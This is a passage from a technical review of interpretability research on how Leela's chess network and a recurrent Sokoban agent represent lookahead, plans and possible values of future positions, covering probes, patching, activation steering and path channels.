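| Queen takes on b1 | 36.0% | 99.3% | 8.3% | 35.8% |

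The direct reading is too low in all six, by about 5 to 28 points. These examples are hand-picked, and given the close match over all 8,648 puzzles, many others must have smaller or opposite gaps. Still, the check supports only a claim about averages and doesn't show that the value head computes this sum on each board.

The agreement is also odd because the value head was trained on games played with tree search, which nearly always finds the correct move in these puzzles. If the value head's ratings of the next boards are right, a player who chose moves in proportion to the search's visits would win roughly 70% of the time. The value head's direct estimate of 21.6% is much closer to the value of playing from the policy alone. A likely explanation is that both heads take the same final activations as input, so any information about the winning line that is missing from those activations is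 missing from both outputs.

### No accurate comparison of the next positions

The 97.0% figure comes from boards the experimenters supplied as fresh inputs, as TD-Gammon's code does for its network. The result shows that Leela can usually recognise the better of two boards when it receives them. It does not measure any value the network computed for those boards while choosing its move.

The disagreement counts against the explanation that Leela internally gives each move the value its value head would give the resulting board, then plays the move with the highest value. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move had a higher value than the move Leela played, so an accurate one-step comparison could not have produced its final choice. Leela also did better in tournaments when outside code ran the value head on every afterstate, which is consistent with this.

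The network may still compare future positions internally, but less accurately than its value head would. The value head has all 15 layers to assess a new board, while a network that must first work out a future position has fewer layers left to value it. A middle layer could also hold a rough estimate that favours the correct move, which the last layers then outweigh. Or the network may compute no values for future positions, only move scores that depend partly on later moves. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities. It also provides little evidence about solved puzzles, where a network that scores moves directly would pick the same move as one that compares future positions accurately.

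Forgotten puzzles would suit a direct test. The average win probability is 21.6% on the puzzle board and 75.6% after the correct move, so a probe that reads only the current value would give a clearly wrong answer for the next position. The test would also need boards with equally low current values where a similar sacrifice fails. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by giving every sacrifice a high value. Sandmann and colleagues trained probes for future moves but not for values.

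### Future moves in the forgotten puzzles

The network might miss these wins because its lookahead fails. To check, Sandmann and colleagues took the three main experiments from Jenner and colleagues and repeated them on the forgotten puzzles. They used the original network, which also receives the seven preceding positions, and paired each altered board with the unaltered board's history. The version without history, which Cruz also used, gave similar results.

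Patching the square where the third move lands again had a large effect. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, it lowered the odds of the correct move more than 95% of the patches to random squares did. Probes located the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Differences between the puzzles may explain part of this gap, because probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

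The researchers also removed the one attention weight in head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In the puzzle with the queen capture on f1, this cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing this weight had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

The researchers also tested how often the correct move's lead depended on this route. They used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected lookahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13. Removing the single weight displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the other weights in the head instead. Removing both the single weight and the corresponding weight in head L13H3 raised the share to 44.4%.

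Information about future moves therefore helps rank the correct move first in many forgotten puzzles, but in most of them the move stayed first even after both cuts. In those puzzles, the information may have travelled by other routes, or a simpler pattern may have been enough to identify the move. The researchers conclude that the network computes the correct solution and then overrides it. The experiments support this conclusion for the solution's moves, but they do not show that the network computed how good the final position would be.

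### The shift towards safe play

Since the network so often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. They measured it with the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older engine whose hand-written formulas score features such as king safety and threats. For each feature c and each layer, they computed

Δc = Σ π(a|s) [c(s′) − c(s)]

where π is the policy read from that layer. This is the average change in the feature if the player picks moves with that layer's probabilities. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

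Stockfish evaluated the next boards in this calculation, so the result shows which moves each layer favours, but not whether the network predicts how safe the next position will be.

To test whether the preference causes the errors, the researchers computed which direction of change in the activations would most affect the final policy's weight on the opponent's threats. They averaged this direction over ordinary game positions and all 64 squares, then shifted the activations after layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing those threats. Applying the same shift to every board recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the shift's direction or strength.

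On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the shift led the network to solve 519 new puzzles but fail 129 it had previously solved. With settings chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

Some of the gain could come from a general push towards forcing moves. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the first correct move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so such a push would help even if the network had found no solution. With the shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it could not have been recovering an earlier success in those.

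The researchers therefore measured how strongly each of Stockfish's features marks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Features that mark these moves more strongly tend to work better for steering. But three of the four safety features, including the one for the opponent's threats, worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. So there is good evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of the errors, though the steering does not depend on any value for the position after the sacrifice.

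Steering the network towards aggression as early as layer 2 worked almost as well. In the forgotten puzzles this recovered, about three quarters of the correct move's gain in log odds arose in the final layer. The early steering mainly weakened the last layer's effect instead of helping earlier layers find a better solution.

Sandmann and colleagues list several limitations. They do not know how the network implements the preference for safety, and Stockfish's features may not match the ones the network uses. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal experiments on only one. They also cannot tell whether the effect is specific to chess or to the way Leela's transformer rescales its activations.

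### What search would have taught the network

The policy head's training target comes from search visits, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the original self-play search on every forgotten puzzle to check whether it preferred a quiet move. On average, the search placed 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions had probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the training target would have favoured the correct move.

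Measured by the policy's training loss, the policy read after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final policy was in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points in ordinary play, so its preferences are useful on most boards.

The researchers then let the full engine search with different limits on the number of positions in its tree. They compared the normal engine with one that took its move probabilities from layer 13 but kept the same value head. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which each played the correct first move:

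| Positions searched | Final policy | Layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When the search is limited to one position, the engine plays the policy's first choice. As the tree grows, search code outside the network gives the value head more future boards to evaluate, and the engine finds moves that the policy ranked too low. The self-play search still missed the correct move in 49 puzzles. In most of them, the value head rated the board after the correct move as losing, so the search visited it only a few times.

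## Plans and their evaluation in a recurrent Sokoban agent

Probes on Leela recover single moves from a line of play, while probes on a network that plays Sokoban recover whole routes. Researchers have also observed a route changing before the agent makes its first move. It is less clear whether the network assigns a value to those routes.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

A Sokoban player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels in this research have 8 × 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. Each move takes the player one square up, down, left or right, pushing any box in the way if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there permanently. Other mistakes that make a level unsolvable are harder to see, such as pushing a box onto a target where it blocks the only passage to another box.

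The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 with every step. An episode ends after about 120 steps if the level is still unsolved.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the agent that later researchers have studied. They call it a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a network layer with a memory that it updates at every step. In a ConvLSTM the memory is a grid, and the same small filter updates every square from the contents of that square and its neighbours. Three such layers sit on top of each other, and the agent runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick:

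s(t) = f(f(f(s(t−1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t))

Here, s is the memory of all three layers, i is the encoded board, and f is one run of the stack. The memory carries over to the next move, so a plan could persist across moves.

The network outputs a policy and a state value. In training, each move changes the weights in the direction

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where g is the reward that followed, v is the value output and π(a) is the probability of the move. Moves that turn out better than v predicted become more likely. The value output helps only in training, since the finished agent simply plays the move that the policy rates highest. This training is called model-free because no part of the program predicts the next board and no training signal rewards such a prediction.

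### Thinking steps and pacing

The agent solved 99% of unseen levels of the standard difficulty, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in learned model of the game. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven. Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start, which gave the network more ticks on the same board. This raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

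Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six of these "thinking steps" (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). The agent can solve some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the agent pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, which they call pacing. Pacing lowers the agent's reward but gives the network extra ticks before an irreversible push. Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level, and six forced thinking steps remove about 75% of these early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. They also retrained the agent with an action for standing still. The smaller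 the penalty for this action, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in loops.

A network that applies rules about the current board could behave in the same way. Extra ticks would help it too, because the filters carry detailed information only from a square to its neighbours, so a wall at the end of a corridor takes several layers or ticks to affect the activations at the entrance. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by its effects on behaviour, so their tests cannot distinguish a planner from a good imitation. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly.

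### A looser definition of planning

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on them. Definitions in reinforcement learning usually also require an explicit model of the environment. A model-free agent has none, so the usual definition would rule out planning before any experiment. Bush and colleagues therefore require only that the agent predict consequences somehow. They argue that this stays close to older usage. Classical AI treats planning as the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists describe it as choosing actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

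These two traditions require different kinds of evaluation, because a sequence either reaches the goal or doesn't, while desirability comes in degrees. An agent that only discards impossible routes could satisfy the definition without assigning a value to any future position. Taufeeque and colleagues would not call this search, because they use that word only for choosing the plan with the highest predicted value.

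### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on 250 million steps of play, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen standard levels. They then looked for two concepts, each of which assigns one of five labels to every square:

- **Agent approach direction** gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
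- **Box push direction** gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the concepts from each layer's memory after the last tick of a step. The smallest probe takes as input only the 32 numbers stored for one square and has 160 weights. A larger one also takes in the eight surrounding squares. The baselines are probes of the same sizes trained on the raw board.

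Most squares are "never" squares, so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it identifies. Each figure below is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores they list for the five labels.

| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
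|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is weak because a single square of the raw board contains almost no information about its surroundings, while the network's memory for that square has had time to collect information from elsewhere. The high scores are still informative because a linear probe with 32 numbers cannot work out a route around walls, so the network must have done most of that computation. The extra eight squares improve the probes on the network much less than the baselines, which suggests that the network stores each square's label mainly on that square.

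The labels, drawn as arrows, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Mistakes are more common in the agent's path than in the box routes, and Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans the box routes first and fits the agent's path to them. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, a similar probe predicted about 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

The arrows show where boxes will go, but not the order in which they will move. If two boxes will cross a square, the label records only the next push. A reader can work out a future board by following an arrow, but neither group trained a probe for the complete board after a given number of moves. The evidence for the first requirement, an anticipated position, is therefore good for individual box locations but weaker for whole boards.

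### How the routes form

Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every tick and saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until the parts met. They compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from the start and the goal at once. Several routes can grow during the same tick. Over five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, the decoded plans predict the agent's later behavior steadily better. Part of this improvement might come from the probes, since they were trained on activations after the last tick of a step and may be less accurate on earlier ticks.

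A set of hand-made levels links the growing routes to the agent's choices. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. Another target is at the entrance, with a second box beside it. Pushing the second box straight onto the target beside it blocks the corridor and loses the level. The agent needed no extra thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors of length 2, but it needed two for length 10 and three for length 14. In decoded examples with the longest corridors, the agent at first planned the push that blocks the corridor. The planned path then grew backward from the far box, and when it reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the second box out of the way.

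Routes also form under conditions that never occurred in training. The probes decode connected routes on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards without an agent, where nothing can push the boxes. On some of these agentless boards, the network forms a plan and later loses it, which Bush and colleagues cannot explain.

### Making the agent take the long way

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector for a label to the network's memory on chosen squares:

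g′ = g + w

where g is the list of 32 numbers on a square and w is the vector that the probe uses to recognise, say, "right". They built 200 levels in which the agent can walk a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which one box has a short and a long route to a target. Normally the agent takes the short way. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short way at every step. They also added the appropriate direction at the start of the long way until the agent or box set off along it. A trial succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long way.

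| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded plan also switched to the long way, so the intervention changed later parts of the plan as well as the next move. Without the "never" labels on the short way, the intervention succeeded less often, especially for the agent's path. The random vectors are about the same size as the probe's, but their results vary widely from vector to vector.

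These levels offer two clear options. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 cases from ordinary hard levels, using an edit that sets the probe's scores to chosen values. Changing the box direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, while changing the agent's direction did so in only 7.1%. The box edit often failed when the new direction would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. When they counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked without such a dead end, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%.

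Together, the experiments give strong evidence that the agent acts on its box plans. They provide little evidence about values, because writing "never" on a route removes it as an option for the agent. A test of value would keep the route available but make it look less rewarding.

### Extra computation and other networks

Bush and colleagues also saved a checkpoint of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each checkpoint, they measured how well probes could read the two concepts and how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved with five thinking steps but not without them. The two measures rose together, but many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation is weak evidence by itself. The interventions provide more direct evidence. In 200 corridor levels that the agent always fails without thinking steps, writing one or two correct arrows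 into its memory often let it solve the level at once.

Plans appear in more than one network design. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRC agents with nine layers and one tick, and with one layer and nine ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found box plans in a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, using a probe that reached an F1 score of 84.5%. The ResNet rebuilds the plan from scratch at every step and improves it from layer to layer. In their conference slides, Bush and colleagues call their own ResNet evidence preliminary. They also describe a different kind of planning in Mini PacMan, a maze game with food and ghosts, where the agent seems to plan only forward and over a varying distance.

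### One level, before and after the revision

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from levels where a short route looks possible but isn't. Bush and colleagues show five hand-made examples. In one, the first decoded plan pushes a box down through a corridor and then sideways to a target. But the box in the corridor would stop the agent from reaching the square where it has to stand to push sideways. Within two steps, the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor.

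A smaller invented level has the same trap. The agent is @, the box is $, the target is o, and a wall is #. Walls also surround the grid.

```
     1 2 3 4 5
 A   @ . . . .
 B   . $ . . .
 C   # . # . .
 D   . . o . .
```

The short route takes three pushes: down to C2, down to D2, and right to the target on D3. For the last push, the agent has to stand on D1, but the only way there is through D2, where the box now is. The agent can't push the box back up either, because there is a wall where it would have to stand.

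The long route takes five pushes. From B1 the agent pushes the box right to B4, then walks around through A4 and pushes it down to D4. It goes through C5 to D5 and pushes the box left onto the target. A probe for box push direction would show the following plans before and after a revision like the one in Bush and colleagues' example:

```
 Before               After
     1 2 3 4 5            1 2 3 4 5
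 A   . . . . .        A   . . . . .
 B   . ↓ . . .        B   . → → ↓ .
 C   # ↓ # . .        C   # . # ↓ .
 D   . → o . .        D   . . o ← .
```

The arrow on B2 turns from down to right, those on C2 and D2 disappear, and four new ones appear. The probe gives each square only its most likely label, so it can't show both routes out of B2 at once. A drawing of the arrows would look like one plan replacing another even if the network represented both for a while.

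The long route takes ten steps and is worth about 8.3 with the usual rewards and the discount factor of 0.97 that Bush and colleagues used in training. The short route leaves the box stuck, so it is worth about −0.3, all from step penalties. If C1 were open floor, the agent could reach D1 from C2, and the short route would take six steps and be worth about 9.4.

### Value, feasibility or overwriting

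At least three mechanisms could produce this revision. The network might give a low value to the position with the box on D2 and a higher one to the position with the box on the target. It might instead run a feasibility check that detects that the agent can't reach D1 and removes the route without rating it. Or the long route might form more strongly and overwrite the short one without the network ever testing the short one.

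Changing one square of the level would help to separate them.

| Level | Value of a predicted position | Feasibility check | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | signal is low for the short route and high for the long one | short route marked as impossible, long one as possible | no signal about where either route leads |
| C1 open, so both routes work | signal is higher for the short route | both routes marked as possible | the stronger route stays, whatever its value |
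| Wall on C4, so neither route works | signal is low, though the arrows may stay for lack of anything better | short route disappears | short route stays |

The check on D1 might not involve a future board either, because a network could learn the pattern "dead-end square beside a corner" from the walls alone and avoid pushing boxes there. To show that the network computes the effect of the box's future location, researchers would need to test it on many layouts in which the box cuts the agent off in different ways.

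No one appears to have run these comparisons as a controlled set, but several published examples are relevant. Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first step, and in all five levels they show, the agent formed a new route. This fits all three mechanisms, because the new wall also changes the input on a square of the old route. They also removed a wall to open a shorter route. The agent switched to it in three of five examples and kept the longer route in the other two. A full comparison of values should have favoured the shorter route each time. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones. With only five chosen examples of each kind, the difference is suggestive at most.

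Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level with two equally good paths to a box. The agent walked three steps to the right, turned back and took the left path. After those three steps, the right path was shorter, so an accurate comparison would have kept the agent on it. However, when the researchers forced a roundabout plan on the agent and then stopped interfering, it usually returned to a better plan. This could come from a preference for higher value, but it could also arise because routes that grow from both ends tend to meet along the shortest connection first.

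The network also revises its plans when boxes conflict. In Bush and colleagues' examples, it sometimes plans to push two boxes to the same target and then sends one elsewhere. They take this as evidence that the network predicts that the first box will fill the target. A rule that allows only one route to each target would produce the same change. The revision sometimes fails, as in a level shown by Taufeeque and colleagues where the agent keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target until time runs out.

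The corridor levels also suggest a check for conflicts. Bush and colleagues edited the second layer to represent the agent walking through the target square at the entrance. The agent then often avoided the fatal push, although they had changed nothing about the box. The same edit was much less effective in the third layer, so they suspect that the network compares the agent's path with the box routes, and that it does this in the second layer or on the way to the third. Such a comparison tests whether two parts of a plan are compatible and doesn't require a value for the result.

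The most direct search for values found none attached to individual plans. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the network's value output. A probe that read the whole grid explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation, depending on the layer, while probes that read single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers looked for different values on different routes in the single-square readings and did not see them. They think the whole-grid probe may work by counting the squares the agent still has to cross, a number that almost determines the value.

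That result concerns only V(s), the value of the current position, because the probes were trained on the value output. The network could represent the value of a rejected route in another form, but finding it would require labels for the routes themselves. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore say with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing the values of several plans. For now, the revisions are better evidence that the network removes failing or conflicting routes than that it rates the positions those routes lead to. Taufeeque and colleagues later traced this pruning to individual channels and weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

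## Activation strength as a value signal in the Sokoban network

The Sokoban network stores each planned push as a number on one square of its memory, and the size of that number helps determine which of two routes a box takes. Taufeeque and colleagues first described these numbers as a learned value function and later compared them, with reservations, to action values. They used the network's weights to trace how candidate routes grow, fail and compete, so we can check what the numbers track.

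### Path channels

The network is the one that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024. The hidden state of each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | Meaning of a strong activation on a square |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
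| Agent movement | 10 | the agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | a future move in any of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Entities | 8 | mostly targets, in some channels boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | no pattern that the researchers could identify |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. If a box will go down twice and then right twice, two squares are active in a down channel and two in a right channel. A researcher can read the plan directly from these grids, whereas the probes that Bush and colleagues trained had to combine information from several channels.

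To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the contents of the squares and the moves that followed. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the actual activations, compared with 21% when they used only the contents of the squares. That baseline is weak because it contains no information about routes, but the comparison rules out channels that merely copy the board.

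Anyone repeating this work has to allow for grids that are often offset from the board by a square or two, and for some channels that mark a planned move with a negative number. A "positive" activation here means one with the sign that marks a move in its channel.

Some path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push while a short-term channel holds the first. After the first push, the network transfers the second to a short-term channel. The network therefore stores some information about the order of the moves, which the square-by-square probes could not show.

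### How a route forms

The network computes each activation from several gates, which are intermediate numbers that depend on the board, the neighbouring squares and the previous tick. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the older memory of the LSTM matters relatively little. Replacing it with its average value at the start of every step lowered performance by about 21%. They therefore simplified the update to

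h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)

where h is the activation, μ is the average contribution of the older memory, i and o are gates between −1 and 1, and j is a gate between 0 and 1. Suppose μ is 0, i and j are both 0.9, and o is 0.8. The activation is then 0.54. If a wall pushes o down to −0.6, the activation becomes −0.40. If a competing direction instead pushes j down to 0.05, the activation almost vanishes, at 0.04. The numbers are invented, but they show how one square can either receive a negative mark or fall silent.

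A route develops in five stages, which overlap in time:

1. **Start.** Filters that respond to the image of the board activate a few squares beside each box and target. For a box, these squares lie ahead of it in the channel's direction. For a target, they lie on the side from which a box would arrive.
2. **Extension.** Small filters called plan extension kernels pass the activation on to the next square. Linear kernels continue in the same direction, and turn kernels start a move in a different direction. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a route tends to turn only where it can't go straight.
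3. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and squares next to boxes add negative activation, which keeps the route from running through or past them.
4. **Pruning.** The extension kernels also carry negative activation along the route, which weakens squares that the route had already reached.
5. **Selection.** Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, and the strongest one suppresses the rest.

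Each filter reaches only one square further, but the network applies its layers nine times per step. On a 20 × 20 board, routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps.

The extension kernels contain part of a transition model because they encode where a box will be after a push, but they don't produce the complete resulting board. After the agent has made a push, a filter that detects the new position uses the opposite sign to delete the arrow for that push, so a negative contribution doesn't always mean that a route is bad.

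### Two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. A simplified sketch, without the agent or the room it needs for pushing, looks like this:

```
     1 2 3
 A   $ . .
 B   . # .
 C   . . o
```

On A1, a down channel and a right channel are both active, and each represents the first push of a workable route. Their activations are similar at first, but over the next two steps the slightly stronger channel deactivates the other. Setting the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero kept both routes active, which confirms that inhibition between the channels removes the weaker route.

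In a toy model, each update multiplies a direction's activation by 1.5, subtracts 0.6 times its rival's activation, and replaces any negative result with zero. With these updates, a small lead in activation becomes decisive.

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0 |

If right had started at 0.10 instead of 0.48, down would have reached 0.72 after a single update. The end result is the same whether right starts nearly as strong as down or far weaker, whereas a set of action values would preserve that difference. To look for the values of rejected routes in this network, researchers would therefore need to read the channels at each tick, before the inhibition has finished.

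### A route that ends at a wall

The pruning is clearest in a 20 × 20 level, but the network trained on 10 × 10 boards. Its output stage only works at the smaller size, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that predicts the next move from the hidden state.

A chain of planned pushes grows backward from the target. It extends up the board in a box-down channel, because a box on those squares would have to be pushed down to reach the target. At a junction, D1, the chain can continue straight up or turn into a box-right channel. The linear kernels are stronger, so it continues up. At D2 it reaches a wall and turns into a box-right channel, and at D3 it reaches another wall.

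The wall makes the activation on D3 strongly negative. The extension kernels carry the negative activation back to D2, and the box-down activation at D1 weakens. That activation had been suppressing the turn at D1, so the turn can now develop. The new chain meets the one growing from the box and completes a valid route. The failed chain is visible in the fifth step and the correct route in the ninth.

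The alternative at D1 comes back because the competing option's activation has weakened. The network keeps no list of untried branches to return to, as a textbook search program would.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the negative activations near D3 to positive ones of the same size. The chain did not retreat, and the network planned a route through the wall.

They then repeated the change on 512 levels, choosing moments when a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

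The long-term result is good evidence that negative activation spreads along routes and removes them. But the change both removes a negative signal and adds a positive one that the kernels can extend. Setting the neighbour's activation to zero would separate the two effects. The success criterion is also based on the next square's activation, not the agent's move.

### Effects on the agent's play

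Two other experiments link the channels to behaviour. In the first, the researchers erased only what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. These results show that the network depends on the plans it has stored. They can't show whether it depends on how strong the stored activations are, because the experiment erased plans and strengths together.

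The second experiment tested whether editing activations could make the agent choose a different move, using a set of 10,000 moves. An edit counted as a success if it produced any of the targeted alternatives.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
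| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Directions found by a probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Directions found by a probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores come from channels that feed almost directly into the output and hold only the next move, so these scores are not evidence about plans. Editing the channels works about as well as using the probe for box moves, given margins of error of two to three points, and much better for the agent's own moves. The researchers think the score of 53.2% is still an underestimate, because the channels for the agent's moves only matter when it isn't pushing a box, and they did not limit the test to those moments.

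### Comparison with action values

An activation in a path channel represents a push from one square in one direction, possibly many steps later, whereas an action value Q(s,a) applies to a complete position. The activation could at most be a local action value, an estimate of how good it would be to push a box from that square in that direction.

Several findings support reading activation strength as a value signal. Information about the far end of a route reaches the squares near its start, much as the Bellman equation passes later values back to earlier positions. Where two branches compete, the one with the stronger activation wins and influences what the agent does. The negative contribution on targets also fits, because the agent loses a point when it pushes a box off a target.

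In an appendix, Taufeeque and colleagues define a value function by its role in determining which plan to choose once a search ends. Activation strength has that role here, but so would any rule for choosing a plan, including a fixed preference for turning left. For the activations to count as values, stronger ones must also correspond to better outcomes.

The researchers' own test is evidence against reading activation strength as value. They used a level with two routes from a box to its target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and wrote both into the network's starting state with two squares missing from each. The network completed both routes and kept the longer one, where its linear extension kernels had produced a higher activation. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network kept the shorter route.

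This network lost 0.1 points per step in training, ten times the penalty in the reward scheme described earlier. If the push onto the target finishes the level, it earns 11 points in total. Ignoring the discount and any extra walking, the longer route is worth 11 − 1.3 = 9.7 and the shorter one 11 − 0.7 = 10.3. An accurate action value would be higher for the shorter route in both versions of the test, regardless of how many squares the researchers left out.

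The agent usually takes the shorter route because each pass of a filter extends a route by one square, so a short route connects first. Once a route has connected, its stronger activation suppresses the others. Someone who only watched the agent would conclude that it values short routes, although the preference comes from short routes connecting sooner. The experiment shows that the more strongly activated route can be the less valuable one when the shorter route doesn't connect first. The starting state was artificial, so the result doesn't show that the agent often makes such mistakes.

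Activations also fade as a route gets longer. This reflects weights suited to small boards rather than a discount on distant rewards. On 40 × 40 boards, the activations fade so much that the network can't complete its routes. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by a constant fixes this on some large levels. In the June 2025 version of the paper, a factor of 1.2 works and 1.4 leaves a plan stuck in a loop, but in the revised version 1.4 works. Activations that fade with distance could still rank routes by length, but the 13-square route won despite the fading.

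The researchers report that the weights that select between directions are also biased. They also describe choices they can't explain, in which moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle switches the plan without any gain. These cases are weaker evidence than the two-route test, because a value estimate can also be noisy.

The mechanism is also limited as an evaluation of future positions because it selects a route for each box separately. Suppose two boxes remain and the first has two routes to its target. The short route leaves the second box stuck, so the agent can earn at most 1 more point. The long route leaves the second box free, so the agent can still earn up to 12, less the step penalties. To prefer the long route by value, the network would need a number that reflects the whole board after the push.

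The published mechanism includes no such number. The network has some ways of avoiding conflicts between boxes and pushes into dead ends, but these can work by cancelling particular moves. A better test would use pairs of levels in which the two routes have the same length and shape, and the only difference is whether the first box's final square blocks the second box. A value signal should weaken the harmful route before the competition between directions begins. The test would need to include many kinds of blockage, since a learned rule could cover the common ones. No one appears to have run this test.

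### The trained value head

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network's ordinary value output probably counts how many squares are active in the path channels. They have not traced this calculation through the weights, but it would fit their earlier probe results for that output.

The number of active squares and the strength of their activation contain different information. In the level with two routes, the 13-square route had the stronger activation, yet a head that counts squares would give it a value about 0.6 lower. The step penalty could therefore affect the predicted value of the current position even though it does not affect which route the network selects.

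Researchers could test the counting hypothesis in the level with two equally good routes. While both routes are active, too many squares are active, so the value output should be too low. The output should rise once one route has suppressed the other, but stay low if researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero. These results would also confirm that the output depends on the plan the network currently holds and does not give each candidate route its own value.

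One possible exception is the activation of a single square in a third-layer channel. It stays constant in the first half of an episode and rises steadily in the second. In their notes on individual channels, the researchers write that it may track value or simply the passage of time. Even if it tracks value, it gives one number for the whole position, so it can't rank two routes.

### The June and December versions

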